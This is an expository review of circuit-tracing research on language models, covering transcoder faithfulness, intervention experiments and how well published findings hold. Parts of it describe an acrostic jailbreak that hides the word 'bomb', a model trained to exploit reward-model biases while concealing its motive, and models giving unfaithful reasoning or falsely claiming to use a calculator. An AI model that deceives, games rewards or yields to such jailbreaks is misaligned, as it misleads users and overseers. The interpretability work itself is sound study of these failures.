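In the public discussion of this work, one reader argued that faithfulness matters only if it affects predictions on new inputs, and asked for inputs on which the CLT's version of the toy network fails. The obvious candidates are inputs other than 1 and −1. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, for example, neuron $e$ gives 2 and the final neuron gives 1, so the original network answers "true" although $c$ and $d$ are equal. There is no reason to expect a table built from the 16 ordinary inputs to reproduce this mistake, but the researchers hadn't tested the CLT's version on inputs like these.

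They agreed that it would be interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, yet a description of how one works would be wrong for the other. The reader was content to ignore such differences, which seems reasonable for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers. But someone who wants to disable one step of the mechanism, or to know whether the model carried out an intermediate step at all, needs to know how the model computes its answer.

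Another reader suggested that the licence case might show only that this particular CLT missed one middle-layer feature. The researchers replied that this is their point, since the training loss rewards CLTs for missing such features. The loss is a reason to expect such misses, but a single prompt can't show how often they happen. The researchers said they were working on more cases.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

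Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a case where a CLT may hide steps. The model should complete the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The PLT graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next layer. The CLT graph replaces them all with features in layer 1.

But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions, so one would not expect from it that suppressing an early Denmark feature would weaken the Copenhagen features in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original model also works the way the PLT graph shows, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

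They use CLTs anyway, partly because the graphs are easier to read and partly because long chains break easily. If the transcoder for one layer lacks a Copenhagen feature, the path cannot be followed past that layer back to the prompt. If each of seven links had a 10% chance of being missing (an invented figure), the chain would be complete less than half the time, since $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. A reader who wants to know which word led to "Denmark" would probably find a short path that omits the reinforcement more useful than a broken one.

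Merging repeated features and skipping a real step look the same inside a CLT, because in both cases an early feature writes to later layers. To distinguish them, researchers can stop a later layer in the original model from reading what an earlier one wrote. The result should stay mostly the same if both layers were adding to the same feature, but the computation should fail if the later layer was computing something new from an intermediate result, as it does in the XOR network when the final neuron can't read the other four.

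A better training method might avoid the problem. The researchers behind the XOR network consider the most promising change to be a penalty that sums the lengths of a feature's decoders, so that nine decoders of length 1 count as 9 instead of 3. They haven't tried this, but someone who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with such a penalty reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh in the penalty may be part of the reason. For a strongly active feature, $\tanh(9)$ is hardly larger than $\tanh(3)$, so the extra decoders still add almost nothing to the penalty.

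Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This limits how many steps a feature can skip and saves compute. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers, compared with about 400 if each feature can write to only five layers. But a feature could still skip steps within those five layers, and information that persists for longer would again appear as a chain of features.

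## Do interventions on the model confirm the traced circuits?

Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions by intervening on the original model. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C raising the logit of the answer. If the original model works this way, weakening A should also weaken B and C and make the answer less likely. Ameisen and colleagues rely on such experiments to find out whether a graph describes the original model or only the replacement model.

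The original model doesn't contain A as a separate unit, so researchers change what A writes instead. They multiply its activation $a_A$ by a factor $M$ and add the difference to the output of the MLP:

$$y^{\ell} \;\to\; y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_A\, W_{\text{dec},A}^{\ell}.$$

Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature, and $M = -1$ reverses its sign. The rest of the original model then runs on the altered residual stream. The researchers apply the transcoder's encoder to that stream to see whether B and C have weakened.

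### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that changing its output at each of them as the model runs can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature accounts for 1 unit of the output of layer 2 and 1 unit of the output of layer 3, and in the original model layer 3 produces its unit only in response to the one from layer 2. Removing the feature should bring both contributions to 0. If researchers subtract 1 at layer 2, the contribution at layer 3 falls to 0 by itself, and subtracting 1 there as well takes it to −1. The excess can become large over many layers.

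One solution, called constrained patching, is to fix the altered MLP outputs in advance. The method takes the outputs from the normal run, applies the change at every layer up to a chosen end layer, and holds the results constant. In the example, the change takes both outputs from 1 to 0. After the end layer, the model computes its MLP outputs as usual.

The drawback is that the MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, weakening a layer-1 feature may weaken a feature in layer 3, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 are already fixed, so some or all of the later effects disappear. No end layer captures the feature's whole effect. Ending the range early leaves out part of what the feature writes, but extending it to the last layer would fix every MLP output, so the intervention wouldn't test how the model responds.

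The acronym prompt that ends in "DAG" shows how much the end layer matters. In its graph, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as "say DA". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as they moved the end layer towards the top of the model.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the CLT's features inside the patched range so that they can respond to the intervention. This includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching leaves out, but errors build up because each step encodes and decodes the activations again. The method is also less useful for checking the CLT, because the responses inside the range come from the CLT itself and not from the original MLPs. The researchers prefer constrained patching for testing graphs.

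### What happened on individual prompts

Ameisen and colleagues report intervention results that largely agree with their graphs. On the acronym prompt, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", which makes sense if those features need both letters.

For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from the word "sport" and one from the name. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group, which fits two separate paths. The smaller effect on the name features is weak evidence, though, because "sport" comes after "Jordan" in the prompt and a later word can't influence features on an earlier one.

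A more specific test uses the addition problem 36 + 59, where the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features on the last-digit path weakened, while those for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95.

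Many disturbances can make a model give a wrong answer, but few would change only the last digit, so this result is good evidence for separate paths. The exact digit is harder to explain. The 8 could come from the model now adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers not to put much weight on such explanations.

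### How well influence predicts the effect of removing a feature

To test more than a few chosen edges, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in their graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. They applied each change from the feature's own layer to two layers later and recorded the activations of downstream features. For each pair of features, they compared the size of the change in the second feature's activation with the first feature's influence on it in the graph.

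The Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of pairs by influence with their ranking by effect, averaged 0.72. It is 1 if pairs with more influence always show larger effects and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. At 0.72, the ranking by influence accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking by effect ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). In the three prompts for which every pair is shown, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

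The correlation doesn't show that the graph has the size or direction of an effect right. It compares rankings, which don't measure size, and it uses absolute values because the influence calculation leaves out signs. If the graph shows A strongly activating B but removing A makes B stronger, the result still counts as agreement.

### Comparing how the two models respond

The correlation concerns individual pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the overall responses of the 18-layer model and its local replacement model. They disturbed both in the same way at one token position, then subtracted the normal activations to find the changes, $\Delta_{\text{orig}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{repl}}$. They measured the agreement by cosine similarity and by normalized squared error:

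$$\cos = \frac{\Delta_{\text{repl}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{orig}}}{\|\Delta_{\text{repl}}\|\, \|\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\|\Delta_{\text{repl}} - \Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}{\|\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}.$$

The researchers disturbed the model in three ways: by changing an earlier feature, by adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and by adding a random vector. They consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic. A random vector may lie mostly in directions the model hardly uses, while the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along encoder vectors.

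One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means the two changes were about 37 degrees apart, which is close in a space with many dimensions, where unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. A replacement that didn't respond at all would have an error of 1, so 0.4 is a clear improvement but far from exact. The two figures are consistent, since two changes of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Across other layers and kinds of disturbance, the cosine for the largest CLT ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

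The agreement got worse over later layers. The directions of the changes diverged gradually, but their sizes diverged so much that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. They suspect the cause is the normalization denominators, which the replacement holds fixed. If a disturbance doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides it by a number twice as large before passing it to the next layer. The replacement still divides by the old number, so its next layer receives a vector twice as long as it should be, and the excess can grow from layer to layer.

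Larger dictionaries didn't help. In the largest CLTs, the directions agreed slightly less well and the errors in size were worse. This fits the finding that larger transcoders in the same 18-layer model seemed to match the slopes of the MLPs less well. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had similar cosines to CLTs and lower squared error one layer after the disturbance. But in the largest PLTs, the error built up slightly faster over several layers, possibly because PLT graphs have longer paths.

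Predictions about the next few layers are therefore more reliable than predictions about the last layers. A short path in a CLT graph may still be unreliable, because a single edge can span many layers.

### Which effects the test guarantees

Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments follows from the way the experiments work. Suppose the graph has a direct edge of weight $A_{s \to t}$ from a source feature to a target. With attention fixed, multiplying the source by $M$ changes the target's input by

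$$(M-1)\, A_{s \to t}.$$

The measured change in the target feature's input equals the edge weight, because researchers inject the source feature's decoder vectors and measure the result with the target's encoder, and the graph computes the edge from the same vectors. If the range of patched layers ends at the target's layer, the original MLPs don't contribute to the change. Removing a source with an edge of 3 to the target will then lower the target's input by 3, even if the original model computes the target in some other way.

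Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such experiments confirm direct edges almost automatically. The indirect effects are informative. In the chain from A through B to C, weakening A lowers the CLT's reading of B, but the original model computes with MLP neurons, not B. C weakens as the graph predicts only if the model's own MLPs, reading the altered residual stream, stop writing what the CLT attributes to B, which the set-up does not force them to do.

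Even a change in C may not be entirely a knock-on effect, because A may also have a direct edge to C, which the experiment would confirm too. The correlation of 0.72 combines direct and knock-on effects, and would probably be lower for knock-on effects alone.

Ameisen and colleagues also hold the original model's attention patterns fixed in these experiments, including the comparison that gave a cosine of 0.8. Their reason is that the graph's edges don't include effects on attention, so fixing attention tests the effects the graph represents. But in normal use, the model can redirect its attention when a feature changes, so its response may be quite different.

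Testing features with frozen attention can be misleading, as the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II shows. Ameisen and colleagues report that activating the "correct answer" features on option C makes the model answer C, but that the answer doesn't change when attention is frozen. A researcher who tested those features only with frozen attention would wrongly conclude that they don't matter. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem in their later experiments on attention by changing features where heads compute their scores.

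### Strong pushes, grouped features and chosen layers

Removing a feature often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values. On the acronym prompt, setting the feature for saying A as the second letter to −1 times its normal value had little effect, and they saw a clear effect only at −5 times. When they added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often used activations well above its usual level.

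Researchers suspect that intervention experiments capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features play the roles the graph gives them. Constrained patching is one reason, since it misses whatever a feature writes after the end layer. Reconstruction error could be another. Suppose the features for "Group" carry 60% of the information about that word and the error nodes carry 40%. Removing the features leaves 40%, which may still be enough for the model to produce the answer. To cancel that remainder, researchers would have to multiply the features by about −0.67, since $0.6 \times (-0.67) + 0.4 \approx 0$.

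This explanation is plausible, but strong interventions still weaken the evidence. A CLT feature is never negative on real text, so the experiment puts the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach. If a feature has an effect only at −5, the model is sensitive to that direction, but the feature's normal activation may not have mattered. A useful control would be an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Self-repair makes the intervention strengths even harder to interpret, because other components may partly compensate for a small change.

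Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, which are groups of features, because a single feature often makes only a partial contribution. The group for saying A had only one feature, but the group for saying D as the first letter had six, and changing one of those six may have little effect even if the group is essential.

Grouping also makes the test easier to pass. Researchers sometimes put features in the same supernode because those features have similar edges in the graph, and then measure the total activation of another supernode. If four of six features affect the target as predicted and two have a weak opposite effect, the total still moves in the predicted direction. The experiment supports the arrow between the two supernodes but not each edge that the arrow summarises.

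For each supernode on the acronym prompt, they also chose the end layer that suppressed the answer's logit most. They did this because features in a supernode write to different layers, so no single end layer suits all of them. But choosing the largest of many results tends to overstate the effect. If 17 end layers gave independent random effects that averaged zero, the largest would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. Neighbouring end layers give similar results, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

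This selection mainly affects the reported change in the answer. The experiment that gave the correlation of 0.72 avoids this problem because it used the same three-layer range for every feature. The change from 95 to 98 is also hard to explain by a favourable choice of layer, since a larger effect isn't necessarily more specific. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They say a graph should ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

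### Tracing a mechanism that was already known

Another check is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means, as the interpretability company Goodfire did in 2025. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it. The task suits a CLT because much of the computation happens in the MLPs.

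Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, of which 79 were active at each token on average. The researchers built a graph for the prompt with the starting year 1711 and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. Then they ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature promoted every possible answer.

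The CLT found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but together they looked less orderly than the known neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Another feature affects the answer only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is 11. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it is active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

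Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might remove some of the distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. The calculation also treats each feature in isolation, whereas the model's answer depends on all of them together, so a general rule could still emerge from many narrow features. But the study reports no interventions on these features, so it doesn't show whether the narrow rules exist in GPT-2 or only in the CLT. It confirms that circuit tracing finds relevant parts of a known mechanism, but not that the graph divides the mechanism correctly.

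### Results from other models and groups

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) reviewed results from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind in an article hosted by Neuronpedia. They found that the graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. The review isn't fully independent, since several of its authors developed the original method, but it covers separate implementations and open models.

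For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 contains the expected steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin". It also has shortcuts directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph alone doesn't show how much the answer depends on the "Texas" step. Finding out would require removing that step.

Hanna and Mueller intervened on a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They studied unfinished sentences that can be read in two ways, such as "Because the suspect changed the file". If the suspect changed the file, the sentence could continue with "he was arrested". If "the file" is the subject of a new clause, it could continue with "was discarded". In circuits traced with transcoders, they found features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence. Changing such features changed how the model continued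 the text. This supports the claim that the features affect the choice between the two readings, on a model and a task that Anthropic hadn't used.

In their review, Lindsey and colleagues also raise the possibility that the lookup features in graphs for addition stand in for a geometric mechanism, such as the helix of numbers for which Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence. Experiments on one prompt can't easily detect this. Suppressing the feature for 6 plus 9 could disturb the last digit under either account, because the feature writes information about that digit whether or not the model keeps a separate entry for the pair. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to compare the effects of many interventions across many sums.

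Another result in the review shows why better predictions can't replace these tests. The researchers further trained a set of transcoders for GPT-2 so that the full replacement model's predictions came closer to the original model's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs became slightly less complete, with their replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705. Neither number measures whether the features respond to changes as the model's own components do.

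More recent work has made replication easier but has added little evidence from interventions. Draye and colleagues report that their 2026 CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B reproduce the behaviour of earlier closed-source ones. They base this on explained variance, replacement scores and completeness scores. Their software lets users intervene on features and groups of features, but in their evaluation they do not compare the predicted effects of interventions with the actual effects. They also note that few applications of CLTs have been published, and name the Goodfire replication and a study of multilingual models.

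Interventions that don't involve a transcoder provide a more independent check, because their results can't come from a transcoder that represents the computation differently from the model. When Arora and colleagues changed the activity of groups of neurons on the Dallas question, most of the changes had the expected effect. But they chose how strongly to change each group, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons' normal activity was decisive.

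## Which published conclusions are weakened, and which hold?

Whether a published conclusion holds despite the gaps in circuit tracing depends on what researchers are claiming. To show that a "Texas" feature helps a model answer "Austin", they need to intervene on the original model and change the answer in the predicted way. Error nodes elsewhere in the graph don't invalidate that result. Showing that the model uses only the "Texas" step is harder, because researchers would have to rule out every other route, and an error node or a fixed attention pattern could hide one.

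| Claim | Evidence it needs | Gaps that threaten it most |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism contributes to the answer | An intervention on the original model with a specific, predicted effect | Unnaturally strong interventions; features that don't match the model's own steps |
| It is the whole mechanism | The answer survives when researchers remove everything else | Errors, pruning, inactive features, fixed attention |
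| Some mechanism is absent | A method that would have found the mechanism if it existed | The same gaps, plus steps that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skips |
| Graph structure predicts something useful | Correct predictions on new data | A change in the type of data |

Most claims in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* are that a mechanism contributes to the model's output, and Lindsey and colleagues usually support them with interventions. But some of the paper's more striking claims are that a mechanism is absent, and these have weaker support.

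### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues report a success rate of about a quarter, which is a rough estimate. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

An invented example shows how much selecting the successes can distort the overall picture. Suppose that a model handles 40% of prompts through a chain of concepts and 60% by looking something up in the text. If graphs give insight for half of the concept prompts and one in twelve of the lookup prompts, the success rate is

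$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 0.25.$$

Chains of concepts would then make up 80% of the successes ($0.20 / 0.25$), twice their true share.

The selection does less harm to a claim about one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues tried not to run interventions until they had picked a case study, and they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the results, so a convincing graph could still fail the test. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because the choice of patched layers can guarantee some changes in feature activations but not a change in the answer.

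### Recalling a state capital

Lindsey and colleagues claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged.

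They also ran a stricter test, in which they replaced the "Texas" features with the California features from the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Many disturbances could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the new state's capital. Swaps needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

The claim that the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas" therefore holds, and the neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found in a Llama model supports it. But the graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues describe as working alongside the longer route. The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because it replaces the "Texas" features with a strong signal for another state.

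Swaps also support the claim that Haiku uses some of the same features in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. This took about four times the features' normal activation, so the experiment is better evidence that the three languages share a usable signal than of how strongly the model relies on it.

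### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". The graph traces this word to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that are active on the line break, before the second line begins. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

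This is good evidence that Haiku can use a word represented at the line break to shape the next line, but it's unclear how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have had no feature for the planned word. The 70% measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it plans on its own.

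Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in open models, testing Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions for planning. A representation must cause the model to write the later word (forward planning) and also a context that suits that word (backward planning).

The models did best on short-range tasks. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to output "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. Removing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped on examples where the model had failed. The effects shrank when Hanna and Ameisen kept all other features at their normal values, so the planned-word features seem to act partly through later features for saying "a" or "an". This is evidence for an indirect path, which is harder to confirm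 than a direct edge.

The couplet results only partly support the Haiku finding. The Qwen models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, end-of-line features make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserted those of another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This shows forward planning, but there was no strong sign of backward planning, because the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

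The two studies also intervened on different kinds of features, which represented sounds such as "-ayed" in Qwen and whole words in Haiku. Many words share a sound, so a sound feature constrains the rest of the line less than a word feature does. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found Qwen features for a particular word, such as "night" just before "in the night", but Qwen seems to use these to plan a short phrase rather than a whole line.

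In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion without using transcoders. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to a single token at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in all the models, though less reliably in those that were worst at rhyming. To test backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. The model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second line had been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters.

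The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two contexts, which could have hidden a modest benefit from the better context. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, so their test is more sensitive. However, a model can pass it by planning only two or three words ahead. For example, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely next word, even if the model chose that ending halfway through the line. Neither result establishes that open models usually choose the last word before they start the line.

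Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what they could read from a model's activations with what the model uses. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B changed its rhyme, in 63% of samples at the best layer. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the rhyming word itself. The Gemma estimate comes from just five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, but it is still far above the near-zero effect in the other models.

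The Haiku result holds as an example of planning at the line break. Ma and Rui's experiments give little reason to expect the same mechanism in another large model. They also show that being able to read a future word from the model's activity at some position isn't enough to conclude that the model is planning.

### Adding two numbers

The conclusion that Haiku uses separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum is well supported, because suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed its answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 98. As further evidence, Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in some journal citations, which don't look like arithmetic. For example, volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

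Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The feature's direct effect on the answer was weak, so most of its influence must have passed through later steps. The swap gave the expected digit, which is encouraging because the earlier suppression experiments on 36 + 59 didn't always do so.

Whether the model itself has a lookup table remains doubtful, because the year would also change if the model added numbers by a geometric method. This weakens the account of how the model computes the last digit, but the contribution to that digit still holds.

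When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The graph contained no carrying step, but it did contain the approximate and last-digit paths, which show that Haiku's description left out real parts of its method. Haiku may still have carried the 1, because an error node or a missing feature could hide that step.

### Refusing a harmful request

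Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which form a toxic gas when mixed, though it will advertise either one alone. Lindsey and colleagues propose that features for particular dangers feed into general "harmful request" features, and that these lead to a refusal. In graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. This supports a shared mechanism, but influence in a graph is weaker evidence than an intervention.

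They also suggest that the model learns about separate dangers from ordinary text, then learns to connect them to refusal during the later training that turns it into an assistant. Part of their evidence is that dictionaries trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. But refusals are rare in ordinary text, so such a dictionary would have few features for them even if the model already represented refusals. This part of the account is only a hypothesis.

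The paper's most detailed case is a jailbreak in which the user asks how to make a bomb but hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Haiku spells out the word, begins to comply and refuses at the start of the next sentence. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't recognise the word before writing it. In the graph, each hidden letter promotes the answer separately, and no feature combines them.

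The graph alone can't establish that the model hadn't yet recognised the whole word, because an error node could contain a weak representation of it. About 10% of the time, the model produces a misspelling such as "BOMBO" or "BOMH", which would be odd if it had already recognised the word. This is some independent evidence for the claim, but it doesn't rule out a weak representation.

The graph also didn't show why the model failed to refuse once the word was in the text, because the relevant features were inactive or only weakly active. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not connected "bomb" with the request to make something. Switching on a "make a bomb" feature at that point, at 10 times its activation later in the answer, could make the model refuse immediately. Switching on features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal only to 6%. The difference supports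 their explanation, although the intervention was very strong.

Fixing the attention patterns matters most for the conclusion about the model's eventual refusal. The graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence promote the word "However", which begins the refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero and kept attention fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without that word. When they let attention respond, the model kept complying. The features were therefore needed for the refusal itself only when attention could respond. Lindsey and colleagues accept that the main mechanism runs through attention and is missing from their graphs. The model also complied for longer when the prompt asked it to leave out punctuation, so the conclusion that sentence breaks matter holds, but the path in the graph doesn't explain why they matter.

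### A model with a hidden goal

In another study, researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The training data included invented documents describing these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model also learned to hide its motive when asked about it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found one that represents the biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only 1 of the same prompts without that format. They then suppressed this feature and related features and looked at four of the model's habits.

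| Habit | Normal rate | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling the user to call the emergency services, after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote, after the same question | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | top answer | "vegetables" instead |

The claim that these features contribute to the behaviour holds well, since the interventions changed what the model wrote on several topics. But the features aren't the only cause. In the graph for the soup question, general cooking features have stronger paths to "chocolate", which suggests that training also built the habit in directly. The features' constant activity doesn't show that they always affect the answer, since a feature can be active without later layers using it.

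The experiment is weaker evidence that circuit tracing can find unknown goals. The researchers knew which goal to look for, and they trained the CLT only on ordinary text and the invented documents, without example conversations. That worked because the documents described the biases at length, so the CLT could learn a feature for them. If a model picked up a goal only from rewards, with no text describing it, a CLT trained this way might have no feature for it.

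### Reasoning that the model writes down

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In one, Haiku had to take the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64. In the other two, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly.

In one problem, the model had to find a cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph traced this value to the suggested 4 and the later 5, so the model seemed to have worked backwards from the hint. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the cosine value away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The conclusion that the hint shaped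 the reasoning holds, and the experiment with changed hints supports it without relying on the CLT. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the hint.

In the other cosine problem, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model guessed. They acknowledge that it could have been computing something the graph missed, perhaps a preference for likely digits. We can therefore be certain that the claim about the calculator was false, but not that the model computed nothing.

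### Predicting mistakes from the graph

Some researchers have begun to use attribution graphs as input to classifiers. A classifier doesn't need a correct account of the model's steps if some property of the graph reliably changes when the model makes a mistake.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and built a graph for each step of a written solution. From the pruned graph they calculated summary numbers, such as the number of active features, their strength, their layers and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the step was wrong.

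They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The tasks were Boolean expressions (which combine true and false values), arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier, same task | Graph classifier trained on one other task |
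|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46–0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55–0.70 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44–0.57 |

The graphs contain information about mistakes. But when a classifier trained on one task was tested on another, it usually did worse than methods that don't need a graph, so it hadn't learned a general sign of faulty reasoning. Training on all three tasks together largely fixed this problem on arithmetic and GSM8K, where the classifier scored 0.91 and 0.71.

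The graph's edges also seem to matter less than its nodes. On arithmetic, leaving out the measures of connection lowered AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the features' activation and influence lowered it to 0.88. A graph with some wrong edges might therefore work nearly as well. For this application, it matters more that the graphs are informative than that they are faithful, and the gaps in circuit tracing are a problem mainly if they make the measurements less stable from one kind of text to another.

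The method's practical value is limited for other reasons. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, or 20 in every 10,000. To catch 19 of those 20, the classifier would also flag about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for everyday checks, and present it as a way to study errors.

Zhao and colleagues examined a case in which the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early in the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). They found an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer and set it to zero, and the model went on to the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. These two cases show that the features can affect the next step. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so suppressing it may only have blocked the multiplication without changing why the model chose it. They also describe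 their analysis as carried out on the model with transcoders in place, and the original model might respond differently.

### Detecting reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation

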